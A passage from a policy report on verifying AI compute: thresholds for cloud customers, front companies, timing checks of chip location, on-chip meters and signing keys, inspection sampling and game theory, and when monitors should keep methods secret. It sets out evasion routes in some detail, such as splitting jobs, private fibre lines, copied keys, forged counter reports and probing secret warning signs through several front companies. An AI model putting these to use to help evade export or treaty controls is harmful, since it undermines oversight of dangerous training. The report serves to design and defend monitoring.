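The November rule would be harder to avoid this way. Each provider's 3,200 chips are more than four times the rule's limit, so the customer would need to split the work across at least 22 unlinked data centres to stay under it. It is less clear whether data centres owned by competing providers count as linked when only the customer connects them. A customer could also stay under a chip limit by training for longer. At the same speed, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six months, but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶.

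### What happened when banks had to check

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their deposits into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim write that regulators hardly enforced the reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports, but also more evasion by customers. In 1986, Congress made structuring itself a crime, even if the money came from a legal source.

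Lowering the threshold is another option, but it creates more work for everybody. In November 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Compliance is already expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022.

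The best evidence on front companies comes from a field experiment that the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman reported in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and asked for a company whose ownership would stay confidential. They randomly varied the emails, so that some hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, some mentioned the international rules on identifying clients, and some offered extra money to avoid those rules.

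In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, and offering extra money made them less likely to comply.

A customer who is refused can ask another firm. If 48% of replies are lax and the customer gets five replies from randomly chosen firms, the chance that at least one is lax is about 96%. The rules were public, but this result doesn't depend on customers having studied them. The main weakness was that so many sellers ignored the rules.

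### How far the comparison with banking holds

Splitting a training run is much harder than splitting a deposit. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but splitting the training run five ways in the example made it cost about a third more. There are also fewer cloud providers than firms selling shell companies, and customers usually negotiate orders worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team. The provider can stop the service months into a run, whereas a bank that discovers a suspicious payment may find the money gone.

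Making it a crime to split a job to avoid the threshold could help, as it did with deposits, but the crime would be harder to prove. Honest companies often rent from several providers to get enough chips, lower prices or protection against failures, so prosecutors would need evidence that the customer split the work to avoid a check.

Shell companies pose almost the same problem here, because cloud customers can buy them from the same firms. Egan and Heim hoped that shell companies would become less useful after January 2024, when the US began requiring companies to report their real owners. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) reported that the Treasury intended to make its narrower approach final, and a revised rule took effect in August 2026, according to NASCUS's *Treasury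 and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*.

Providers can check more than the documents customers give them. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. The software can expose a careless front company before a sale, but it can't monitor the customer afterwards. It would also be very hard to identify a front company from filings if a government had given it real staff, a real product and several years of accounts.

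### Publish the threshold, keep the warning signs private?

Providers want precise rules because they may face penalties for breaking them. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the 2024 proposal demanded "risk-based" checks without adequately explaining what would count as compliance. Publishing the rules also helps deter violations, since a ban on splitting jobs can't discourage anyone who hasn't heard of it. It is also fairer to customers, who can challenge a refusal only if they know the rule.

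A secret threshold probably wouldn't stay secret. Every provider would need to know it, and customers could estimate it by comparing which orders led to requests for documents.

There is a stronger case for keeping secret the signs that prompt a provider to investigate. Bank customers can know about the $10,000 reporting threshold, but banks must keep reports of suspicious activity confidential. A cloud scheme could likewise publish its threshold and list of required documents, but not the exact combination of funding, traffic and order size that triggers an investigation. The regulator could change that combination if it leaked. It could also investigate some smaller contracts at random. If it investigated 10% of them, a customer who split a job into five smaller contracts would have a 41% chance of at least one investigation.

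Private indicators would flag some honest customers. Suppose 2,000 customers rent enough chips to deserve attention, and five of them are front companies. If the indicators catch three of the five and wrongly flag 5% of the others, investigators have about 100 innocent companies to clear. A government team could manage that, but a start-up that loses its chips for two months during an investigation may not survive. The regulator could reduce the harm by letting service continue during most investigations, but a real front company could then keep training too.

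## Do location and usage checks built into chips hold when their design is public?

Some proposals would check where a chip is by timing how long a signal takes to reach it and come back. That time is much harder to fake than the paperwork a front company gives a cloud provider, or a serial-number sticker that a smuggler can move to another box. Other proposals would have the chip count or limit its own calculations. Both kinds put part of the monitor's equipment inside a device that the operator owns and can take apart.

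### Three ways to locate a chip

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, compares ways to check a chip's location. A chip could use GPS to find its position, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, but satellite signals may not get through a data centre's walls, and an operator can fake them with about $200 of equipment. A chip could instead report nearby Wi-Fi routers or phone masts, which would place it to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities. That would usually require an extra antenna, and operators can falsify these readings too.

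The remaining option is to time messages between the chip and servers in known places. This locates the chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. That is often precise enough for export controls, because the monitor mainly wants to know which country the chip is in.

### Why the timing method can be public

The timing check has three steps:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
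2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The greatest possible distance to the chip is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km a millisecond. A signal can cover 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

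The random number stops the operator from preparing an answer in advance. Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help, because the number still has to travel to the chip and back for a signature. The operator can slow the reply down, but this only makes the chip look further away. An extra 90 milliseconds would raise the limit on the chip's distance from 1,000 to 10,000 km, and a circle with that radius covers half the Earth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide area would be a warning sign.

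Strictly, the limit should use the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second. At that speed, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly still can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away.

To estimate a chip's position more precisely, a monitor might assume that messages travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, but an evader who knows this can exploit it. IAPS warns that a private fibre line avoids the congestion and detours that slow ordinary traffic. Suppose replies from a chip 1,500 km away normally take 30 milliseconds, but a private line cuts this to 15. A monitor that assumed the usual speed would place the chip only 750 km away. Using the physical limit instead would avoid this error, because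 at fibre speed a message can travel 1,500 km and back in 15 milliseconds.

IAPS therefore considers the problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world unsolved, but thinks it is probably worthwhile to start checking soon that chips are not in restricted countries. This check needs only an upper limit on distance, which the operator can't reduce by studying the method.

### Keys, servers and silence

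These checks depend on the signing key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to answer a location check while the real chip worked in China. If every chip had its own key, a copied key would compromise only one chip.

James Petrie, a hardware security specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. But researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial secure processors. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect cloud customers from one another, according to Ansari, and they don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically.

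The monitor also needs landmarks close to the chips, especially near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply from the chip in less than a millisecond to rule out a move across the border. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also counts, and a signing time of 5 milliseconds would add 500 km to the distance limit at fibre speed. An operator who knew where the landmarks were could choose a declared site with poor coverage, although the monitor could respond by renting a server nearby.

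IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers, so a monitor might not have to build its own. Even the highest figure is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the Super Micro case.

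The simplest way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. This hides its location, but the monitor still knows which chip is missing and who last had it. IAPS suggests that regulators could investigate such chips, reduce their capabilities remotely or disable them.

Many chips will stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as a fault, a network failure or time in storage. Even if only 1% of the world's frontier AI chips were not reporting at any given time, the monitor would have to account for about 200,000 of them. It therefore needs a deadline. For example, it might ask to see any chip that has not reported for two weeks. Secure sites with no internet connection would need regular inspections instead.

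Such a rule would have made the fraud alleged in the Super Micro case much harder, because new servers that missed a deadline to come online would have raised questions well before the audit. But the rule has to cover chips in storage too. Otherwise a smuggler could claim that any server that wasn't reporting was still in its box.

### What CSET expects from location checks

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers expect location checks to help enforcement in two ways. The checks would give investigators leads by flagging chips that were not where they should be. They would also make smuggling more expensive, which should deter some of it, though Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much. The aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since no system could stop every smuggler.

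The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. This suggests the result does not depend on one convenient assumption, but every scenario came from the same kind of model, and nobody has yet tested a timing system against real smugglers. Feldgoise also says the timing method has serious limitations.

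CSET's *export controls* page recommends combining a timing system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspections would be especially useful against copied keys, because a computer with a copied key can answer a distant server in place of a missing chip, but an inspector who opens the case can see that the chip is gone.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

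The bill would not necessarily lead to timing checks, because the Commerce Department could choose what kind of "chip security mechanism" to require. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would allow software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

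Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow servers or prepare replicas. Companies could therefore comply with the law either with a check that still works once its design is public or with an audit they can predict.

In July 2026, a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Chow (2026) reported that Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains.

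On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

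### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, the association and other industry groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Transformer also reports the argument that a new chip design usually takes two or three years, although the timing method may need only a firmware update, which could take as little as six months by one IAPS estimate.

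Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this account from an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster has an interest in the bill's success and says Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

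Even so, the account is plausible. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had already acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. Faisal reports that it can track processors for US government audits.

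A feasible system may still be easy to evade. Nvidia would not say whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling. If the software relies on what the customer's machines report, an operator may be able to forge that data, as with other telemetry.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers in the region, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a weak argument against using location to catch smuggling, because a smuggled chip has left the country it was sold to.

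### Three meters inside the chip

An operator can keep all its chips where they belong and still use them to train a forbidden model. A monitor could require a meter inside each chip that counts calculations or stops the chip once it reaches a limit, instead of classifying the work from telemetry. Ansari compares three designs, two of which would need new hardware. The third would adapt functions that chips already have.

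Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number, a licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature. If the allowance runs out, the block makes its circuit fail.

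Having many blocks is supposed to provide protection, because an operator would have to defeat them one by one. But the blocks are identical, so a trick that exploits a design flaw in one might work on all of them. They are also physically exposed across the surface of the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against an attacker who disturbs a block's power supply or measures its electrical activity.

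Another design puts a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a protective enclosure. All instructions and data would pass through it, so it could count operations and keep records of how the operator trained a model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip. Engineers could concentrate their defences on one enclosure, but a single successful attack would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

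The cheapest option is to use the performance counters already in the H100. They count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and a licence could set a maximum. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined evader. It might still be adequate for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but Ansari favours the guarantee processor for international agreements.

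### What one stolen key would unlock

The three designs use secrets in different places, so a leak would do different amounts of damage.

| | Many small blocks | Guarantee processor | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be public | The circuit design and the authority's public key | The processor design and the rules it applies | What the counters measure and how software reads them |
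| What must stay secret | The authority's licence-signing key | A key in each device, and the keys that sign licences and software | A key in each chip, and the manufacturer's firmware-signing key |
| Effect of copying a key from one chip | None, because the chip holds only a public key | The thief can forge that device's reports | The thief can forge that chip's reports |
| Effect of stealing a central signing key | The thief can license every chip that accepts the key | The thief can forge licences or install altered software on many devices | The thief can install false counters on many chips |

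An operator who dissects one of the small blocks finds no key worth stealing. But the authority's public key is permanently built into the chip's circuits, so if the matching secret key leaked, the authority could not switch to a new one without replacing the chips. Kerckhoffs wanted to avoid this problem, so he insisted on a key that its users could change. Designers could reduce the risk by building in several public keys and requiring signatures from most holders of the matching secret keys. If three of five holders had to sign, a thief would have to steal three keys.

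An operator may not need to steal a key to falsify a counter's report. A signature proves which chip sent a number, but not that the number is correct, so an operator who can change the count before the chip signs it gets a valid signature on a false report.

The length of a licence also affects how much a smuggler gains. With a month left on their licences, 10,000 stolen H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, but with a day left they could perform less than a tenth of that threshold. However, if licences lasted only a day, a short failure at the licensing authority could stop honest data centres worldwide. One proposal that Ansari describes would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it, though for anyone training a large model the effect would be nearly the same.

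None of these designs has a working prototype. Timing checks, by contrast, can start with chips already in use.

### Why publish the design of a security chip?

According to Ansari, the guarantee processor's designers recommend building it from open-source security hardware such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are published designs for a root of trust, the small component that checks everything else in a system. Anyone can check the circuits for mistakes or hidden functions.

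A public design is especially useful between rivals. If an American company sold China a monitoring processor with a secret design, Chinese engineers would have to trust the company about what it did. If the design were published, both countries could check that the processor counted operations and did not also copy the model's weights. The design would probably not stay secret for long anyway, because a government with thousands of the chips could take some apart.

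Publication also helps attackers look for flaws, and the owner of a monitored chip has no reason to report one. The best time to publish is therefore before manufacture, when engineers can still correct the circuits.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the most serious threat from a government, because one hidden change during design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run. Inspectors could dissect a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. If 1% of the chips contained a visible change, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors might still miss very small changes.

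### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

A tamper-proof device would prevent anyone from altering it or reading its secrets. A strong safe is meant to be tamper-proof. A tamper-evident device, such as a numbered seal on a container, may not stop an attack, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find later.

Ansari argues that the right standard depends on who might attack the chip. Companies trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing protections can address. Well-funded criminals could also buy tools for physical attacks. For both groups, protections only need to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules.

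A government can use laboratories that edit individual circuits on a chip, so no manufacturer can credibly promise to keep a government out of chips it owns for years. Ansari therefore prefers tamper evidence for treaties. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to make sure that cheating would leave detectable evidence.

This standard works because physical attacks are slow. Suppose a laboratory needs a week to extract the key from one chip without ruining it. Fifty laboratories would need almost four years to do this to 10,000 chips. If they had attacked only 1,000 of the 10,000, an inspector who examined 30 at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one attacked chip. A software flaw that works on every chip would undermine the standard, since exploiting it might take minutes and leave no physical trace.

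Tamper evidence also depends on inspectors getting access to the chips. An operator could hide a scratched enclosure by refusing inspection, so a treaty would have to count a refusal, or too many missing chips, as a violation.

### Backdoors and off switches

Some critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to give officials access to encrypted communications. Chinese authorities have also questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea, according to Transformer. The company worries that foreign customers who distrust American chips will eventually buy from Huawei instead.

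Fears of a backdoor are mostly misplaced for timing checks. The chip only has to sign a random number, so the check reveals roughly how far the chip is from the server and nothing about the customer's data. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, published by a group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The firmware could still contain something else, but if Nvidia published the code and customers could confirm that their chips were running it, outside experts could check.

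The reply that anyone can inspect an open design is much less convincing for licensing. The small security blocks are off switches, and a foreign government can object to that without finding a hidden function. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. An open design would show buyers exactly how the licence worked, but whoever held the signing key could still refuse to renew the licence during a trade dispute or a war.

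Ansari regards sovereignty as a political problem that better engineering can't solve. The International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and can't shut down their reactors remotely. Some designers would require a majority of governments to approve a licence, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. But they haven't decided which governments would hold the keys, or what should happen to the chips if some of those governments don't respond.

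## What should monitors keep secret?

A monitor can keep secret how it checks, or what it will check next. The choice of what to check next works like a cryptographic key, because the monitor can replace it regularly. If the monitor draws up a list of servers in the morning and tests them that day, the list will be useless to a spy by evening.

### Sixty servers out of 10,000

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 servers and 5% of them are replicas of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case. An inspector picks 60 at random and tests each one. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. That chance stays the same even if the operator knows how many servers the inspector will test, how the tests work and how the inspector picks the sample. But if the operator knows which 60 the inspector will pick, it can make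 sure those are genuine, and the chance of finding a fake falls to zero.

The number of tests needed depends on the share of servers that are fake and hardly at all on the size of the site. With 5,000 fakes among 100,000 servers, 60 tests would work just as well. If only 1% of the servers were fake, 60 tests would have a 45% chance of finding one. As a rule of thumb, an inspector who tests *n* servers and finds no fakes can be 95% confident that the share of fakes is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a share of 0.1% or more therefore takes 3,000 tests.

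The list of servers to be inspected has to stay secret only until the inspector reaches them, but a leak the day before would give the operator time to move genuine machines into the chosen racks. It is safest to choose the servers on site, just before the test. The operator also needs protection, because an inspector could pretend to choose at random while picking the rooms that an intelligence agency wants to see. A simple solution is for each side to seal a number from 0 to 9,999 in an envelope. They then open both envelopes, add the numbers and use the last four digits of the sum to pick a server. Neither side can control the result if the other chose its number at random.

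The calculation also assumes that the test reliably distinguishes replicas from genuine servers. If it detects a replica only half the time, the chance of finding at least one replica falls from 95% to 78%. If the inspector only reads labels, and every replica has a convincing label, the chance is zero however many servers the inspector picks. Genuine servers can also fail a test that is too strict. If 1% of them fail because of ordinary faults, a site with no replicas would have at least one failure in 45% of inspections, so the inspector would need to examine any failed server more closely before accusing anyone.

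### Why announce the odds?

The theory of inspection games suggests that it can be a good idea for a monitor to tell an operator how likely an inspection is. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an "inspectee" who could gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, argues that it is natural for the inspector to be a "leader", who announces a strategy and commits to it.

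For example, suppose an operator could run a forbidden job in either of two months, and the monitor can inspect only once, which catches the job only if it is running at the time. If the monitor misses the job, the operator gains 1 point and the monitor loses 1. If the monitor catches the job, the operator loses 1 point and the monitor still loses half a point, because it would have preferred the operator to obey.

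If the monitor keeps its plans secret, the only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. A monitor that expected the operator to obey in the first month would save its inspection for the second, and an operator that realised this would cheat in the first. In the stable outcome, the monitor inspects in the first month with probability one third, the operator cheats that month with probability two thirds, and the monitor loses 0.67 points on average.

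Suppose the monitor publicly commits to the same one-third chance of inspecting in the first month, and decides with a roulette wheel that both sides can watch. An operator that cheats in the first month has a two-thirds chance of gaining a point and a one-third chance of losing one, so it gains a third of a point on average. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the monitor will use its only inspection and leave the second month uninspected, so waiting also gains the operator a third of a point on average. The monitor can make waiting the better choice by slightly raising the chance of a first-month inspection. The operator then obeys in the first month and cheats in the second only if the inspection has been used. This halves the monitor's average loss, to 0.33 points.

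The monitor gains because it must do what it announced. Without the announcement, it would be tempted to skip inspecting an operator that seemed likely to obey, and the operator would know this. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that the operator obeys as long as the monitor has inspections left, for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations.

The penalty has a large effect on how long that is. The formulas in the same paper give these results for a monitor with three inspections to use over 12 months:

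| Penalty if caught, compared with the gain from cheating | Chance of an inspection in the first month | Chance that inspections run out before the year does |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25% | 75% |
| Equal to the gain | 22% | 55% |
| Ten times the gain | 9% | 5% |

When the penalty is large, a small chance of inspection each month is enough to deter the operator, so the monitor can use up its visits more slowly.

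If a monitor makes a fixed number of inspections each year, operators can count them and cheat safely after the last one. The monitor could instead have a 25% chance of inspecting each month, regardless of earlier inspections. Operators would then expect to lose by cheating in any month, provided that the penalty was more than three times the gain. The monitor would still average three inspections a year, but about one year in 20 would require six or more, so it would have to keep some inspectors in reserve.

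These models assume that an inspection always catches a violation in progress and never raises a false alarm. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and still concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure leads the operator to obey. The models also assume that the penalty matters to the operator, which is harder to defend. A government that expects a secret model to decide a war may not fear any penalty a treaty can impose. It would then learn its chance of getting caught from the announced odds but would not be deterred by them.

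### A secret profile can be probed

Monitors rarely want to inspect purely at random, because some operators look much more suspicious than others. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) explains how concentrating on those operators and keeping the signs of suspicion secret can fail. Its example is the passenger screening system that American airports introduced in 1999, which compared each passenger with a profile and picked out the highest-scoring 3–8% on a flight for closer checks. The government kept the details secret because it believed that criminals could easily defeat the system if they knew them.

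Chakrabarti and Strauss argue that criminals didn't need the profile's details, because passengers could tell when security staff singled them out. A group could take harmless trips to learn which of its members the system ignored, then rely on those members. Suppose an airport has enough staff to check 8% of passengers closely. If it picks them all at random, every member of the group faces an 8% chance of a check, whatever the group has learned. If it uses the profile to pick 6% and picks the other 2% at random, a member whom the profile ignores faces only a 2% chance.

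The private warning signs that a cloud regulator might use are a profile of the same kind. Suppose they flag 60% of front companies, which would be excellent against an operator with only one. An operator that sets up ten very different front companies has a 99% chance that at least one will go unflagged, and it can find out which by renting a few chips through each.

This kind of probing works only if attempts are easy to repeat, the profile stays the same and the evader can see the result. A regulator can make each of these conditions harder to meet. It can change the warning signs often, and it can investigate a suspicious customer quietly for weeks before asking for any documents. The profile will also catch evaders who never think of probing it. But when a monitor estimates the detection rate it can count on against an informed evader, it should include only the random checks.

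### Trackers in the packaging

Secret methods are more useful when evaders can't easily test them. An evader that doesn't know what the monitor looks at has to guard against everything it might look at, and may overlook the one thing that matters. For example, US authorities hid location trackers in chip shipments, but only in selected ones they thought likely to end up in China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in China* (2025) explains that the aim was to build cases against smugglers.

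At least some smugglers knew about the trackers before the public did. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them. An affidavit in a criminal case that month quoted a message telling a defendant to check some servers for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully". Experienced smugglers therefore probably learned very little from the news report. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities used trackers, and there is no public count of how many the smugglers miss.

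Trackers may still be useful now that smugglers expect them, because smugglers don't know which servers contain one. If the authorities put trackers in five of every 100 shipments, a careful smuggler has to search all 100, and a single missed tracker could reveal a warehouse's location. Trackers are harder to keep secret than a random inspection list, because a smuggler can find a tracker by taking a server apart but can't learn next week's inspections that way. Smugglers may also be able to deceive a tracker without finding it. Thieves who steal data-centre equipment in transit have faked GPS signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

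Outsiders can't measure how many violations a secret detector misses or how many innocent operators it flags. Kimpson and colleagues reported that one disguise hid 73% of observations from their power detector, and other researchers can now look for a better detector or a better disguise. Outsiders can't do this for a method that an intelligence agency never describes. The agency may also have to choose between showing its evidence, which could teach the accused what to hide, and asking other governments to trust its claims without seeing the evidence.

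### The photograph of Pokhran

The United States faced this choice in December 1995, when its satellites detected signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran. According to Burr (2013), ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph of the site to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. India did not test then, but in May 1998, under a new government, it set off several nuclear devices at the same site and took American intelligence by surprise.

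A popular explanation is that the photograph taught India what to hide. Clark (2021) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, which says the meeting gave India an excellent understanding of the signs that American analysts looked for. In 1998, Indian crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Clark also thinks that India drew the satellites away by staging preparations at a missile range more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, gave that story little credence.

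Other writers give the photograph less weight. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a briefing for Congress, says only that the American protest "may have" given India some insight, and puts more emphasis on analysts' assumption that India would not do something so costly. Burr accepts that India learned from 1995, but says it also learned from earlier episodes. He adds that satellite images could have provided a warning in 1998 if anyone had analysed them in time, which suggests that India's concealment was far from perfect.

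India's decision not to test in 1995 may have contributed as much to the Americans' surprise in 1998 as the photograph did. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, suggests that the decision helped convince analysts that India would hold back again. According to DNA India, he blamed the surprise partly on American intelligence and partly on good Indian security. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, argues that the United States had failed for years to see how India's reasons for and against testing were changing. The party that won the 1998 election had often said it wanted to test, so Fair thinks only the timing should have been a surprise.

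The best reason to doubt that the photograph was decisive is that the United States also failed to predict India's first nuclear test, in 1974, 21 years before Wisner showed anyone a photograph. Richelson finds the official explanations for the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar". The photograph probably made the 1998 tests easier to hide, but the Americans might well have missed them anyway.

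Showing the photograph also had a benefit. Best reports that many observers credit the American protest with stopping the 1995 test, and India did not test for another 29 months. A monitor that could delay a dangerous training run that long might reasonably decide that the delay was worth revealing a method.

A monitor can sometimes act on secret evidence without showing it. Suppose a treaty allows 20 inspections a year, 15 at sites drawn by lot and five at sites the monitor chooses without giving reasons. If a secret source points to a hidden data centre, the monitor can use one of its five chosen visits to collect evidence there that everyone can examine. The operator will suspect that something gave the site away but won't know what.

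### When does disclosure help the defender?

Computer security experts often say that secrecy is a poor defence, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts with how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, which apply to compute monitoring roughly as follows:

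| | Disclosure helps monitors little | Disclosure helps monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps evaders little** | Public domain: data centres give off heat | Open source: how to check a chip's location by timing its replies |
| **Disclosure helps evaders a lot** | Military: which shipments contain trackers | Information sharing: the warning signs of a front company |

The timing check should be public, like open-source software, because outside experts can find mistakes in it, and an operator who reads the description still can't make a signal travel faster than light. Monitors should keep the list of shipments with trackers secret, because publishing it would greatly help smugglers without benefiting monitors. The warning signs are the hardest case, because dozens of cloud providers need them and any provider could leak them.

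A monitor that uses a detector to recognise training from a chip's telemetry could publish the detector's method and test results but keep the trained classifier, and the data needed to rebuild it, private. Outsiders can find the detector's weaknesses only if they know its method and results. But evaders who had Rahman and Tajdari's trained classifier escaped detection up to 94% of the time.

Swire also considers how often an attacker can try, because secrecy works best against a first attempt and much less well if attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn as they go. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), his model has a variable for how much they learn each time, and he thinks secrecy helps surveillance a great deal.

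| What the evader is trying to beat | Cost of one attempt | What the evader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a power or telemetry detector | A little computing time | Whether the alarm went off |
| A cloud provider's warning signs | A small contract | Whether the provider asked questions |
| An audit of servers | Possible loss of the supplier, or prosecution | Whether the fakes passed |
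| Satellite surveillance | A whole building | Usually nothing, unless somebody comes to inspect |

Secrecy is therefore most useful to satellite analysts, because the builder of a disguised data centre may wait years without learning whether the disguise has worked. Wisner gave India this kind of feedback when he showed it the photograph. Secrecy is least useful for a detector that an operator can copy and run in private, since the operator can use it to test ways of avoiding detection.

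Swire's conclusions also depend on who the defenders are. A military organisation can identify its own people and order them to change a procedure, so it gains little by telling everyone else. Publication is more useful when there are many defenders, no private way to reach them all and nobody who can give them orders. An intelligence agency is like the military organisation. A treaty body with dozens of member states is closer to the case where publication helps, because it would struggle to share a secret with all of them without telling the state it suspects.

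### Equipment that both sides can open

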